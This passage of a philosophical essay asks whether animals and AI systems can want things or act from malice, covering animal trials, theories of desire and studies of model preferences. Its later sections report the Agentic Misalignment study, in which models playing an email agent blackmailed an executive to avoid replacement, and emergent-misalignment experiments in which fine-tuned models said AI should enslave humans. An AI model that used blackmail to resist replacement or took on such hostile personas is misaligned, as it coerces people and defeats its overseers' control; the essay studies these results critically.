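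By the twentieth century, English prosecutors had to show that a child of ten or over knew the act was seriously wrong and not, in the words of ICLR's *Doli incapax*, "merely naughty or mischievous". Parliament abolished the presumption of *doli incapax* in 1998. The old rule was closer to Watson's view than the maxim suggests, since it made guilt depend on what a child could understand. But it required only that the child could recognise a serious wrong, whereas Watson's account requires an understanding of what people owe one another.

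### The sow of Savigny

Medieval courts also tried animals. In December 1457 officials in Savigny, in Burgundy, arrested a sow and her six piglets for killing a five-year-old boy, Jehan Martin. *Pigs Might Try* reports that the court heard at least nine witnesses and that three lawyers were present, one perhaps for the defence. The judge found that the owner should have watched his animals more carefully but that the pigs were responsible. He sentenced the sow to hang by her hind feet.

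The court acquitted the piglets even though they had blood on them. Robert Chambers's *Book of Days* (1869), quoted in All That's Interesting's *Inside The Strange History Of Animal Trials*, attributes the acquittal to their youth, their mother's bad example and the lack of direct proof. Lack of proof would be a reason to acquit anyone, but youth and a bad example are excuses for someone who might have known better. If the judge really gave those reasons, he was treating the piglets much like children. However, Chambers was writing four centuries later and may have made the reasoning sound more human than it was.

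Towns took these trials seriously. *Animal Trials* notes that they paid judges and hangmen their usual fees, and that jailers charged as much to feed a pig as to feed a human prisoner. When the Norman town of Falaise executed a sow in 1386 for killing an infant, somebody dressed her in human clothes. *Medieval Animal Trials* (2013) suggests that people who were used to stories and pictures of animals behaving like humans came to believe that animals were nearly as rational and moral as humans, and so deserved punishment. *Pigs Might Try* suggests instead that the trials gave villagers an illusion of order in a frightening world. On that explanation, nobody had to believe that a pig could tell right from wrong, and a town might hold a trial for the sake of the dead child's family.

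On either explanation, the court doesn't seem to have asked whether the sow wanted the boy to suffer. She probably wanted to eat. In 1587 a court apparently accepted a similar motive in the case of some weevils that had damaged a vineyard. According to The Public Domain Review's *Bugs and Beasts Before the Law*, it held that they were exercising their natural right to eat, and granted them a vineyard of their own. If the judge at Savigny did blame the sow, he held her responsible for a killing that probably involved no malice. Someone who calls a child innocent of malice because the child is too young to blame makes the opposite mistake.

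### Bad motives without responsibility

The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks some animals act from moral motives, though in IAI's *Animal Morality* he calls the idea of putting animals on trial "silly". Philosophers usually distinguish moral agents, who are responsible for what they do, from moral patients, whose interests matter morally. In *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, Rowlands (2012) adds *moral subjects*, which are at least sometimes moved to act by moral considerations. He describes an elephant called Grace who stays with another elephant in distress as night falls. If Grace were human, he says, we wouldn't hesitate to credit her with a moral emotion. In his view, she can have one without being able to examine her motives or ask whether they are good, but because she can't do this, she isn't responsible for them.

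If this is right about compassion, it should be right about malice too. Grace has to represent the other elephant as suffering and want the suffering to end, and a malicious elephant would differ in wanting it to continue. Neither seems to need an idea of right and wrong. Malice therefore seems to count as a bad motive even in an animal that can't know it is wrong. This holds even if compassion counts as a moral motive only because it is a response to suffering, which really is bad, since malice is also a response to suffering, and a thoroughly wrong one.

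In *The Moral Agency of Animals*, Ring argues that Rowlands's moral subjects merely *respond* to moral reasons, because acting for a moral reason requires keeping track of it as a reason. But Ring also thinks Rowlands sets the standard for responsibility too high, since few humans examine their motives as carefully as Rowlands requires. Ring believes some animals are responsible for what they do.

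That would allow for animals that are both malicious and to some degree blameworthy, at least to their own group. Chimpanzees retaliate against thieves, but that doesn't show that the thief understands a complaint. A chimpanzee that stops stealing after losing its food a few times may have learned only that stealing leads to retaliation. Better evidence would be a thief that gave the food back, or tried to make peace with its victim, when it had no punishment to fear.

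## Whether AI systems want anything

A chimpanzee that steals food clearly wants it, whatever the animal understands about right and wrong. It is much less clear that a chatbot wants anything, even when it says that it does. AI systems can now plan, write and debug complicated programs, but they may be able to reason very well without wanting anything. A film zombie is the opposite case, since it seems to want brains but can hardly think.

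### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a large artificial neural network that works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes how developers train one. They give the network the beginning of a text, and it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "The cat sat on the", it should give "mat" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. The developers then adjust the network to improve its predictions, and repeat this over a vast amount of human writing.

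At this point the network can continue almost any text, but it isn't very good at conversation. So people or other AI systems rate its responses, and the developers adjust it again to make highly rated responses more likely, often by reinforcement learning, or training by reward. This training largely produces the helpful assistant that users talk to. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser and a code editor. When a user gives the agent a task, it breaks the task into steps, carries them out and tries something else if they fail.

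Learning to predict text doesn't obviously give a network desires. A network can learn what a jealous husband is likely to say without being jealous. Training by reward is a better candidate. On the function-based theory of desire, a state that survived this training because it produced helpful answers might be a desire to help, if training can give a state a function as evolution does. Schroeder's learning-based theory offers less support for such desires, because it requires a being's own representations to drive its learning. In reward training, a separate program usually calculates the reward, and this kind of learning normally stops before the public uses the model.

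The task itself may also give the agent a desire. Butlin, who argued that hunger is not a desire, has also written about whether systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents. The devaluation test for rats is easy to adapt to these systems. Suppose an agent is collecting prices for a report, and the user mentions that the client no longer wants the report. A good agent stops at once, without having to collect more prices and find them useless. It does better on the test than the rats that had pressed a lever 500 times. But the rats stopped valuing the food because it had made them ill, while the agent stopped valuing the prices because of what the user said. If the agent wants anything for its own sake, it more likely wants to do what the user asks than to have the prices.

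### Why most theories allow language agents desires

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that nearly all the leading theories imply that some existing AI systems have beliefs and desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident consists of a language model and a program that keeps a written record of what the resident observes. The model rates how important these memories are, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for each day. One resident, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, went round the whole town inviting people, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers to plan it.

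On an action-based theory, the resident plainly wants to hold the party. Interpretationists such as Davidson and Dennett should agree, because it would be hard to say what those conversations had in common without mentioning the party. The residents also use their goals to decide which observations deserve attention, so an attention-based theory may count them as having desires too.

The main exception is the pleasure-based theory, which implies that the resident wants nothing if it can't feel anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that duty can move people without pleasure, and that we could know visiting aliens had desires before we knew whether they were conscious. Smithies would respond to both points as he does to the Vulcan doctor example, by saying that being moved to do something isn't the same as wanting to do it.

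One might also object that the resident's "desire" is only a sentence in a file. If somebody replaced it with a sentence about preventing all parties, the same model would work just as hard against them. This doesn't show that the resident has no desire, since a surgeon who could rewire a person's brain precisely enough could change what that person wanted. But it suggests that the desire belongs to the resident and not to the network, which would serve either goal equally well. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) similarly attributes free will to the whole system that a computer runs and not to the computer, just as we attribute it to a person and not to a brain.

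List defines a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved, or a ranking of such states, and thinks many AI systems have desires in this sense. He treats being easy to predict from the intentional stance as evidence that something is an agent, whereas Dennett thinks it is what makes something an agent.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that an interpretationist should look for explanations in terms of beliefs and desires that predict accurately, cover a wide range of situations and are easy to use. "The apple wants to reach the ground" is easy to use, but it predicts very little, because we have no independent way of telling when an apple wants to fall. Such explanations work much better for modern language models. If you tell one that Lu is a professor of French history, it may reply that Lu teaches students and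 reads French. Anyone can predict this by supposing that the model believes what you told it, whereas it would be hard to predict from the numbers inside the network.

That example is better evidence of belief than of desire. Lederman and Mahowald's other argument concerns intentions. It challenges the view that a language model is like a library, which passes on what authors meant but means nothing itself. A model can make up a name, such as "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, that no author has used that way. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for someone. So if the new name refers to Robespierre, the model seems to have had an intention.

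Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), by contrast, argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions, so their output has no literal meaning. People can still learn from it, which helps explain why it seems meaningful. Someone who is unsure whether models intend anything will probably be just as unsure whether "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone, so the example adds only a little to the case for desires.

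### The chat game

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, interprets language models as generously as he can and still finds that they want almost nothing. He asked an early version of ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked where Sally should go if she wants to visit the town where her favourite author, Balzac, was married, and it again answered Berdychiv. Frankish thinks we can predict such answers only by supposing that the model believes Balzac was married there.

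Frankish thinks desires are different because the intentional stance assigns a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People want to inform and persuade one another because they can't survive without cooperation. A language model doesn't have to keep itself alive or reproduce, and Frankish can't see how it would benefit from informing anyone. He therefore credits it with a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player receives text and has to respond as a cooperative speaker would. A chess computer similarly wants only to play chess. On this view a chatbot never really advises or warns anyone, and Frankish calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a lot and want very little.

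The appeal to needs is doubtful, since people want many things that meet no need. Milligan's man, for example, wants his friend's theory about a distant planet to be true. Frankish also says that we credit people with more desires than the chat game requires because what they say fits with the rest of what they do. But agents with tools now do much more than talk. If a coding agent's test fails, it will probably change the program and run the test again. We can predict this from a desire to make the program work, but not from a desire to chat. Frankish could answer that the game now includes whatever a cooperative assistant would do, but then the one remaining desire looks very much like a desire to be helpful.

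Goldstein and Levinstein agree that it is natural to explain a coding agent's work by its desires, but they have several doubts about that explanation. The agent's goals come from the user, and many agents begin each session with no memory of the last one. Their behaviour also depends on the original training, the later training, the developer's instructions and the user's, with no clear order of priority.

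The first two doubts don't seem decisive. A soldier may want to take a hill only because an officer ordered it, and a man with dementia can want to find his wife without remembering that he looked for her yesterday. It matters more if an agent's goals form a patchwork, because then there may be no single thing it is trying to achieve.

### Whose desires they would be

Murray Shanahan and colleagues have argued that a language model is better understood as playing roles. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, describe this as the view that a model is a combination of a huge number of possible characters, including the helpful assistant, and has no stable identity. When the assistant says it would love to help, it may be like an actor playing Hamlet who says he wants revenge. The actor has desires of his own, such as for good reviews, but the model may have none.

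Shanahan and colleagues also point out that a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious reason to deny that language models have desires. They suggest two answers. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to beat you at chess and another wants to write you a good poem. These desires would last only as long as the conversation. Or perhaps the model itself has a lasting desire behind all its conversations, such as to please the user, and it contradicts itself because it says what it thinks each user wants to hear.

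The comparison with an actor is also less convincing once the model can do things outside the conversation. An actor who plays a travel agent doesn't book any flights, but a model that plays one and has access to a booking site may book them, and look for another route if the first is full. Whether we attribute the desire to book the flights to the model or to its character matters little on an action-based theory, but a great deal on a pleasure-based one, because somebody would have to enjoy the prospect. Ajayi and colleagues add that researchers have connected characters to stable representations inside models in later experiments, so the assistant may be more than a superficial role.

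### Parts that care

Late in his career, Dennett came to think that a genuine mind needs parts with simpler minds of their own. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, develops this idea, which Dennett took from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. It claims that a being really cares about something only if its parts also care, in simpler ways. To avoid an endless series of smaller and smaller carers, Deacon starts with physical processes that help keep each other going. Living things are built from such processes, and their parts have to work constantly to maintain themselves. The parts of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, don't have to, and the abstract suggests that the same may be true of language models.

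The abstract illustrates this by comparing a company with a club of volunteers. A company still aims at profit after it replaces an employee, but a club's aims change when it gains or loses members, because they come from what the members want. Success is also harder to fake with the club. Somebody could satisfy a company that cared only about profit by altering a spreadsheet, but they would have to fool every member to satisfy the club.

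This may well be a good account of having something at stake. It is less convincing as an account of desire, because the company is still trying to make money even if none of its employees cares whether it does. The view also reverses some earlier conclusions. A bacterium might care about sugar in a very simple way, although nothing in it seems to represent sugar as a goal, and the resident of Smallville would not care about the party it had planned in such detail.

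### Measuring what models prefer

Researchers have also tried to settle the matter by asking models to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They repeated the questions with the options in the opposite order, and then looked for a set of values that would explain each model's choices. In their analysis, the chance that a model chooses x over y is

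P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is the average value of an outcome to the model, σ² is how much that value varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Suppose a parrot has an average value of 1 and a goldfish has an average value of 0, and both variances are 0.5. The result inside the brackets is 1, so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

Assigning a value to each option won't describe a model's preferences well if they often go in circles, as when it prefers a parrot to a goldfish, a goldfish to a hamster, and a hamster to a parrot. Mazeika and colleagues found that circular preferences became rarer as models got larger, and made up less than 1% of cases in the largest. They concluded that these models have real value systems, including some troubling ones in which AI systems matter more than people. But a critic can rank 500 films consistently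 without wanting to see any of them again, so a consistent ranking isn't enough to show desire.

Ajayi and colleagues doubt that the rankings are very consistent. Someone who prefers a good hospital to a new bridge should still prefer the hospital if it is made better. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between every version and the same 30 statements, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

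| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This test is strict because a single different answer out of 20 could make a model fail, even if its choices followed the right order almost perfectly. Still, the largest model did worse than the middle one, which doesn't fit the claim that coherence simply grows with size. All three models did better with reasoning, as a person who had answered too quickly might.

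A model's choices may also be inconsistent because it has several sets of preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models who should die in dilemmas about a runaway car. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Such circles were too common to be random variation around one ranking, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. One model behaved as if it had nearly five rankings, and another as if it had only one.

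Chawla and colleagues call this a "parliament of thoughts" and suggest that it comes from training on the writing of millions of people who disagree. If they are right, it may be a mistake to ask what *the model* wants. But the models also gave circular answers when asked to compare the populations of American cities, two at a time. A city's population doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so circular answers alone aren't evidence of competing desires.

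### When the context changes

Small details of a question can influence a model's choice. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that models seem to favour the first option more strongly when the question is phrased as a command. Such details wouldn't normally affect the choice of a person who wanted one of the options.

For *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. They either asked the model to choose directly or told it to choose as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' rankings of 50 outcomes were very similar overall across these contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean identical rankings). For instance, the models reliably preferred saving a life to receiving money.

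The details changed much more. On average, 60.8% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least two of the contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio between their values was about two and a half times as large in one context as in another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven regions of the world. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

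Perhaps the context changes the model's estimate of what the user wants it to write and not its preferences, much as a journalist may give different opinions in an editorial and in the pub. Trhlik and colleagues leave this open, but they show that removing the context doesn't reveal a truer preference, because the models often gave unusual answers without it. Models also differ in how easily context affects their answers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a test in which 30 models chose between short-term and long-term rewards in eight kinds of scenario. For some models, the share of long-term choices differed by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while for others it hardly changed.

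### Whether models work for what they prefer

Rats show what they want by working for it, and Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They first had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities. The resulting rankings were consistent enough to predict 94% of the choices that the researchers had set aside. The models then wrote essays, grant proposal summaries, technical failure reports and translations for a supposed competition. The researchers told each model that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if its entry won. A panel of AI judges compared pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

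| First prompt | Second prompt | How often judges preferred the work from the first |
|---|---|---|
| Promised an outcome the model ranked high | Promised an outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urged the model to do its best | Did not | 76.8% |
| Called the model "world-class" | Called it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promised something harmful | Promised nothing | 40.5% |

The models did no better work for outcomes they had ranked high than for outcomes they had ranked low. Urging them to try harder improved their work, so they weren't already doing their best. They may not have believed the sponsor existed, but then it is odd that promises of harmful outcomes made their work worse. Training to avoid harm may explain that effect, and on an action-based theory of desire, a trained reluctance to contribute to harm could itself be an aversion. If the rankings that Mazeika and colleagues measured have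 no effect on what a model does, they are much weaker candidates for desire.

Other experiments suggest that models' preferences do have some effect on their behavior. Zhou and Ackerman mention that Slama and colleagues found in 2026 that models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models worked on a task that led to a donation, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive it. Persistence may be a better sign of wanting than the quality of the work, since a person who cares about a charity may collect donations for longer without getting any better at it.

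In all these experiments, somebody has told the model what to do, so a general desire to follow instructions could explain much of its behaviour. A better test would give an agent a task it can finish early, then leave it with its tools and nothing else to do. If it used the spare time to promote outcomes it had ranked high in other contexts, and found another way when the first failed, it would be hard to say that it wanted only to please the user.

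## Whether harm done by an AI system can be malicious

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship and kills four of the astronauts on board. A court trying HAL for murder would have to decide whether it had *mens rea*, the guilty mind that most serious crimes require. Daniel Dennett's essay *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), which The MIT Press Reader republished as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), discusses what a machine would need to have *mens rea*.

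### What HAL would need

A mind can be legally guilty without feeling anything. Dennett points out that the law doesn't excuse cold-blooded murderers for their lack of emotion, and thinks that Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could be guilty of murder. Legal guilt depends mostly on purposes and beliefs, and many computer programs have simple versions of both. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a game of chess in 1996, the program found the winning attack itself. But it had no opportunity to do wrong, because it could only play chess and had no way to cheat.

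Dennett thinks that to be morally responsible, a machine must also have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, so that it can notice and criticise how it makes decisions. HAL seems to meet this condition, since it remarks that it can't rid itself of a suspicion about the mission. The machine must have some understanding or empathy about human life too, but only a "modicum", because people don't excuse adults who are bad at imagining how others feel. Dennett expected machines to get this knowledge by living among people, or by copying it from a machine that had done so. Language models have instead learned much of it from text.

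HAL could meet all of Dennett's conditions for responsibility without being malicious. It kills the crew because two of them plan to disconnect it, which it thinks would endanger the mission. If they had dropped the plan and posed no other threat, HAL would presumably have left them alone. A machine might also be malicious without meeting Dennett's conditions, as Frankfurt's wanton could be.

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that a moral agent need not be conscious, but that existing AI systems lack the mental states needed to act intentionally. If that is right, none of them wants anything, so none is malicious. But some AI agents plan, and try another way when they fail, which is some reason to doubt that they lack these mental states.

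### The taxi that doesn't stop

Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit, comes across a man lying in a dark, narrow lane. Stopping or turning round would cost time, and nobody would find out if he drove on, so he runs the man over. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, compare Travis with Tesber, a self-driving taxi that has learned to maximise profit and does the same thing for the same reason. They argue that Tesber is to blame if Travis is:

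1. An agent is to blame for an act if it acts that way because it has an intrinsic desire for something bad, or because it lacks an intrinsic desire for something good.
2. Tesber can have intrinsic desires.
3. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people.
4. Tesber runs the man over because it lacks this desire.
5. Therefore Tesber is to blame.

"Blame" here means what Shoemaker calls attributability. In this sense, we can fittingly call Tesber ruthless and disapprove of what it does, but that doesn't mean we should resent or punish it. The first step comes from Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of good and ill will. For the second, Altehenger and colleagues rely on the main theories of desire, most of which seem to allow that Tesber wants profit. They think even the pleasure-based theory leaves open whether it does, since nobody knows which physical states are enough for feeling.

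The fourth step is less obvious than it looks, because not every absence explains an outcome. Crops can fail because it didn't rain, but not because aliens neglected to make every living thing immortal, even though immortal crops would have survived. Altehenger and colleagues conclude that an absence explains something only if the missing thing could easily have been there. Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill people. Altehenger and colleagues think that toddlers and dogs could not easily have had such a sophisticated desire, and that this is why we don't blame them.

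This account makes blame depend, oddly, on whether engineers could easily have changed a system's goals. If two taxis want exactly the same things and run over the same man, but engineers could easily have changed the goals of only one, then only that one shows a lack of good will. Altehenger and colleagues' second defence is that it wouldn't be so bad if dogs and toddlers turned out to be blameworthy in this mild sense.

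Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that robots can't be responsible because engineers give them their characters, much as a manipulator might change a person's. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a ruthless act is ruthless wherever the ruthlessness came from. This seems right about malice too. People who learn about Robert Harris's childhood feel sorry for him but still think he was cruel.

Tesber is indifferent rather than malicious, though, like the factory owner who dumps solvent to save money. Tesber would be just as pleased if the lane were empty. Altehenger and colleagues also imagine a combat drone whose only intrinsic desire in battle is to kill people, and say that it shows ill will. This is closer to malice, but whether the drone is malicious depends on what it represents. If warm dummies would satisfy it equally well, it only wants to hit things of a certain shape and temperature.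 Even a drone that ignored dummies and searched for real people might want them dead without caring whether death was bad for them, as a collector may want butterflies dead.

### Knowing what pain is like

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) denies that a machine like Tesber has desires or any quality of will. Véliz compares algorithms to philosophical zombies, which can help and hurt people but feel no pain, empathy or guilt. A person might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping because they know how aching arms feel and care about the shopper. A robot making the same offer wouldn't know or care, so on this view the shopper's struggle would only trigger an instruction, not give the robot a reason to help. Véliz concludes that a being that can't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons.

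If this is right, a machine can't be malicious either, since malice, like compassion, requires some understanding of suffering.

But people can wish things on others that they have never felt themselves. A man who has never had a kidney stone can hope that his rival gets one. Véliz could answer that he has had other pains and can imagine this one. But many harms, such as bankruptcy, disgrace and death, aren't feelings, and a machine could represent them and how much people want to avoid them without having felt anything. So the argument from understanding pain shows at most that an unfeeling machine can't want pain as something that hurts. The broader claim, that nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing, is part of the old dispute about whether desire requires consciousness.

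Véliz also says that you can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. This was more convincing in 2021. People now routinely change what a language model does by explaining why it should do something else. Véliz could reply that these explanations work only as further instructions, but that is no longer obvious.

### Evil without malice

In *Sinful AI*, Wilby (2023) asks when an AI system could be evil and not just harmful. Wilby starts from P. F. Strawson's view that to be responsible is to be a fitting target of attitudes such as resentment. We may excuse tactlessness in someone who has little sympathy for others, because tact takes a good deal of sympathy. We don't excuse the same person for torture, because even a little sympathy is enough to see that torture is wrong.

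Wilby applies this to machines. If an AI system is only a tool, we manage or repair it rather than blame it. But a system that plans well and has a weak capacity for empathy could be to blame for an atrocity, even if we would excuse its lesser failings. Wilby thinks such half-social systems are more likely to be evil than fully autonomous ones, which would take a fuller part in human practices of blame, remorse and forgiveness. That is doubtful, since taking part in these practices doesn't guarantee respect for them. Harris, for example, was an adult who understood what people demanded of him and rejected it.

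On Wilby's account, an evil act is so extreme that the usual route from blame through remorse to forgiveness breaks down. An indifferent machine could do something that terrible, so evil in this sense doesn't require malice. The "artificial evil" that Aslantatar (2025) discusses in *A new problem of evil?* doesn't require malice either, because the label identifies where a harm came from, whether or not anything wanted it. Philosophers of religion distinguish moral evil, which people do, from natural evil, such as earthquakes, and artificial evil would combine elements of both.

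### Blackmail in a staged company

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive. Costa (2026) describes and criticises the study in *The Ghost in the Grammar*. In the scenario, the model plays "Alex", an agent that oversees a company's email and has the goal of promoting American industry. Alex reads that an executive called Kyle is about to replace it with another system and is having an affair with a colleague. In one run, Alex threatened to send details of the affair to the board unless Kyle cancelled the replacement.

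| Model | Runs in which it resorted to blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79% |

These models all date from the first half of 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. They also don't show how often the same models would have blackmailed anyone in ordinary use, because the researchers kept revising the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely and tried to imply that blackmail was the only way to protect the model's goals. In one version, Kyle's colleagues had already failed to change his mind, and nobody could reach him or the chief executive before the deadline.

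The threat is good evidence that the models didn't want to harm Kyle for its own sake. Alex offered to keep the affair secret if Kyle gave way, whereas someone who wanted Kyle disgraced would hope he refused. The reasoning that models wrote before acting also supports this. One model called its plan "risky and unethical" but thought it might be the most effective way to get Kyle's attention and force a delay. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal why a model acts, so varying the situation would be a better test. The experimenters could have Kyle cancel the replacement and see whether the agent exposed him anyway. They could also give the agent an equally effective but harmless way to stop him.

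The purpose of the blackmail is harder to identify. Anthropic's researchers found that a model could resort to blackmail when threatened with replacement, but also when its assigned goal conflicted with the company's new strategy and it faced no threat. A wish to survive therefore can't explain every case.

Costa thinks the study is wrong to look for any such wish, because a language model only continues a text in a likely way. The emails form a story about an affair, office gossip and a capable agent that a dubious executive is about to destroy, and blackmail is a likely continuation. Giving the model a name and a job makes it more likely to write as a person would, and people in stories usually try to survive. On this view, the different models shared a tendency to continue a story coherently rather than a tendency to misbehave. Costa also complains that the researchers describe the models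 as protecting their own goals when the prompts supplied those goals.

Costa is right that the design of the scenario explains much of the result, and that words such as "insider threat" encourage readers to imagine a scheming employee. Costa also argues that a "blackmail rate" presupposes something that chooses to blackmail, but we can count how often a coin lands heads without thinking that it chooses to. And an explanation in terms of likely words doesn't rule out one in terms of goals, just as an explanation in terms of neurons doesn't rule out Kyle's desires.

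The two explanations also make different predictions. If the models were mainly continuing a story, removing the gossip and hints of betrayal should make blackmail much rarer, even if the agent kept its goal and its knowledge of the affair. If they were mainly pursuing a goal, these details should matter less than whether blackmail would work. Neither explanation gives any reason to think the models were malicious.

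### Models that talk like villains

Other models' answers have come closer to stating a desire to hurt people. In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a set of eight, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some answers stated that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

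The model apparently became hostile because the assistant in the training examples seemed to be harming someone who trusted it, and the model may have learned to write as the sort of character who would do that. The flawed code alone doesn't seem to have been responsible, because the trained model didn't become hostile when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

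Researchers at OpenAI later found evidence for this inside the model. They used a method that separates a network's activity into distinct patterns, called features. Some features became more active after the bad training, and the most influential one also responded to the words of morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it in a normal model produced hostile answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model made them less common. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely removed the problem. Costa objects that Anthropic's researchers, who mapped 275 such character types in a January 2026 study, were treating patterns in language as if they were personalities. The objection is a fair warning about words, but the OpenAI experiments show that at least one such pattern affects what a model does.

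An actor who plays Iago has no ill will toward the actor playing Othello, and would stop if his colleague were really hurt. A model that plays a villain may have no desires of its own that would make it stop. Suppose the villain gets access to a real email account and tries to ruin a user's reputation. It tries again when the first attempt fails, gains nothing else from the harm, and would stop if the user turned out to be fictional. On an action-based theory of desire, the system running this character would want the harm for its own sake, even though it learned the part from novels.

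The emergent misalignment experiments don't show a model making an effort to harm anyone in particular. Saying something cruel in answer to a question takes no effort. In one answer, a model wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it, but even at face value that is a wish for safety more than for anyone's suffering. Good examples easily remove the hostility, but this doesn't settle whether it was malicious, since a person's malice can also be brief.

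Evidence from a model's internals could eventually be more reliable than its statements about itself, which can be deceptive or mistaken. Researchers can already find a feature that is active when a model gives a hostile answer, and check that changing the feature changes the answer. But a feature that responds to villains in general doesn't show what a system wants, because most villains hurt people for money, power or safety. To find malice, researchers would have to identify how the system represents a victim's harm and show that this representation guides its plans even when the harm serves no other goal. As of late 2026, they can sometimes say that an answer came from a hostile character, but the persona studies don't establish that a system wants anyone's suffering as an end in itself.

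### Why the motive matters in practice

An indifferent system can be extremely dangerous. Wilby mentions Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that exists to make paperclips and turns everything into paperclips, including people. It has nothing against people and would spare them if that led to more paperclips. A system that wanted people to suffer might not spare them even then.

A simple formula shows why. Suppose a system values each outcome at

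its own gain − (k × people's gain)

where k measures how much it wants people to lose. An indifferent system has a k of 0. The numbers here are invented.

| | System's gain | People's gain | Value if k = 0 | Value if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Conflict | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The indifferent system prefers the agreement, which is better for everybody, while the spiteful one prefers conflict even though it gains less that way. People could still get the spiteful system to cooperate by giving it 7 and keeping 5, which it would value at 4.5, but they would have to give it more if k were higher.

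The difference between indifference and spite also affects threats. An indifferent system makes a threat to get something. If people refuse, it has no reason to carry out the threat unless it wants others to believe it next time. A spiteful system would welcome the refusal, because it wants to do the harm it threatened.

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing large-scale suffering, have studied spite in AI as a distinct risk. One worry is that systems could become spiteful by training against one another in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, a system that wants to win and a system that wants its opponent to lose make the same moves and earn the same rewards. Developers could tell them apart only by putting them in a situation where both sides could gain.

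According to the orthogonality thesis, which Myers and Everett (2026) explain in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. If the thesis is right, intelligence alone doesn't make a system kind or malicious. More capable models do tend to agree more with human moral judgments, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to deliberate safety training.

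### How people judge machines

Many people will attribute a guilty mind to a machine without any evidence about its internal workings. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), more than 500 people read about a human, a company or a robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. Participants judged all three similarly, and were about as willing to say that the robot knew of the risk, or even wanted to cause harm, as they were to say this of the human or the company. They seemed to mean this literally, since most didn't take the option of saying that the robot had these states only in a metaphorical sense.

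Participants blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it didn't, although people usually blame one another more for bad results. Stuart and Kneer suggest that participants may have sensed that blaming a robot could let the people behind it escape blame.

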